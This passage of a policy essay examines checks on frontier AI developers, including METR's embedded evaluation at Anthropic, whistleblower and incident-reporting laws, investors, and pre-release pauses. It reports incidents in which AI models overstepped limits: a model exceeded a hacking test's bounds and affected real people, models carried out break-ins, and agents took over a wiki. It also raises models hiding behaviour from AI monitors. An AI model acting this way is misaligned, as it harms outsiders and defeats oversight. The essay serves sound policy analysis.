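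Anthropic redacted much more from the next report, which assessed how quickly it was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers advance.

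The difference between Anthropic's public and private reports shows why the access matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

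Outsiders therefore learned of the private doubts in about three months, while DuPont's findings on liver damage took about 20 years to reach them. But the public has to rely on METR's account of much of the evidence.

Anthropic announced formal terms for METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR's team "employee-like access", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within set categories and decides what falls within them. Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) lists privileged communication with lawyers as one example. The tobacco companies used that privilege to hide scientific research. METR can, however, say publicly whether it thinks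 a redaction is justified.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, but examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. The charge of closeness looks weaker because METR published two critical reviews in the seven weeks after Gyges's piece.

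### Employees

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job.

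No public evidence shows which account is right. The researchers also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, outside evaluation will be weaker too, because evaluators learn much from staff who talk freely.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but not to outside evaluators or newspapers. An employee who went to the press, as Pav Gill did at Wirecard, would therefore get no protection from it. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go to the press in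 some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. Neither law offers rewards, which seem to have led many more employees to report health care fraud in the United States.

### Regulators

Three sets of rules give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
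| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |

(The EU's AI Act itself says only "without undue delay". The code is a voluntary way of complying with it.)

These deadlines are short, but they generally start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, which California's SB 53 probably would not have covered anyway. The law covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Break-ins that hurt nobody probably fall outside it too. As with DuPont and PFOA, the company makes the first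 judgement about whether its own information is serious enough to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale.

Congress could also replace the state rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to critics by citing the company's support for SB 53, among other costly decisions.

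The US government has acted much faster through its power over releases. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Frances Kelsey had a similar power over thalidomide, but the law set out how she could use it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether the government is looking for the right dangers.

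### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It must now publish quarterly and annual reports, describe its main risks, and disclose certain events, such as a material cyberattack, within four business days. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects employees who report that the company has misled investors, and short sellers can bet against its shares.

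A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Harm to outsiders is therefore material mainly when it could cost the company money, which is why investors tolerated cigarettes for so long. Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares after it had disclosed its models' break-ins and the false police tip. Buying was reasonable, since the incidents had done little damage, but it suggests that investors won't punish near misses.

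Investors may punish caution, because delaying a model delays its revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the public interest, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to.

### After an accident

The incidents of 2026 were small focusing events. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In September a congressional committee held a briefing on loss of control over AI, and METR's wider access followed in October.

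These responses took weeks, but the technical fixes were narrow, mostly concerning internet access during tests. A serious accident would probably bring strict rules against whatever had caused it. Regulators would learn much less from it about gradual harms, such as a model that slowly becomes more flattering, or about a model that had successfully hidden its behaviour. An accident large enough to disable governments or markets might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

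People would also argue about the cause. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later backed away from this explanation. Congress would be likely to choose a proposal that somebody had already drafted, and AI companies are drafting some of them.

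### If AI replaces the people who object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system rebels. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, a company that employs fewer people can spend more on lobbying, while its former workers lose bargaining power.

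For corporate harms, the argument is strongest for employees. The physician at Louisville and the lawyer at Wirecard could object because their employers needed someone to do their jobs. Mowshowitz describes a critic of Anthropic who complains, among other things, that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. As that share grows, fewer people will see what is happening inside the company. An AI system could also object, but the company trains it and decides who reads its objections.

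The argument is weaker for courts, because a judge can order a company to hand over its logs no matter how few people it employs, and logs are usually more complete than memos. Kulveit and colleagues also don't measure how far the mechanism they describe has progressed.

AI can also speed up correction. After missing one break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed:

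```
9,200,000 / 60 / 2,000 ≈ 77 years
```

The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that caught only half of all break-ins would still find all four about one time in 16. Claude was also checking other Claude models, and it might share their blind spots or overlook their misconduct. A better test would use another developer's model and include known cases planted among the transcripts.

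AI companies also publish more about their own failures than tobacco or asbestos companies ever did. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reproduces section headings that include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training on misaligned behaviour. But the companies still choose what to publish and when. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months before disclosing it.

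### Checks before release

Checks before release don't have to wait for an injury, but they need enough time to find the danger:

| Check or waiting period | Length |
|---|---|
| METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing | 10 business days |
| US government access under the June 2026 framework | Up to 30 days |
| Time Kelsey had to object to thalidomide's first application | 60 days |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | 78 days |
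| Wait that Amodei proposed in November 2026 | 60–90 days |

Pre-release tests are the cheapest of these proposals, but ten days is very little time for them. METR (2026) said in its summary of tests on the earlier Mythos 5 that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. Tests at release also come too late for dangers from a company's internal use of a model.

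**Staged release.** A developer can give a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Everyone else has to wait for the benefits, and a small group can miss a rare harm. If none of *n* early users suffers the harm, the highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is about:

```
3 / n
```

Ruling out a harm that affects one user in 100,000 therefore requires 300,000 early users without a single case. It also requires a reliable way to detect cases, and the harm has to appear during the trial. Early users may be more careful than the public.

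**Required pauses.** Amodei's proposed wait would apply before a much stronger model helps build the next one, so it would also cover internal use. METR's assessment would fit within 90 days but not within 60. Suppose each 90-day wait costs $50 billion in delayed benefits, and that evaluators would catch half of the flaws that could cause a $5 trillion loss. The wait is then worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above:

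```
50 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 2%
```

If evaluators caught only one flaw in ten, the threshold would be 10%, so a pause is worth little unless someone uses it to look for flaws. Foreign developers who did not have to wait could also catch up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it supposedly restrained. Established developers can afford compliance more easily than new ones, but a rule limited to the most powerful models would spare most small companies.

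Voluntary pauses avoid that objection but are easy to abandon. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in the third version of its safety policy, dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The biologists who paused their gene experiments before Asilomar had little to lose by waiting, while an AI developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a competitor.
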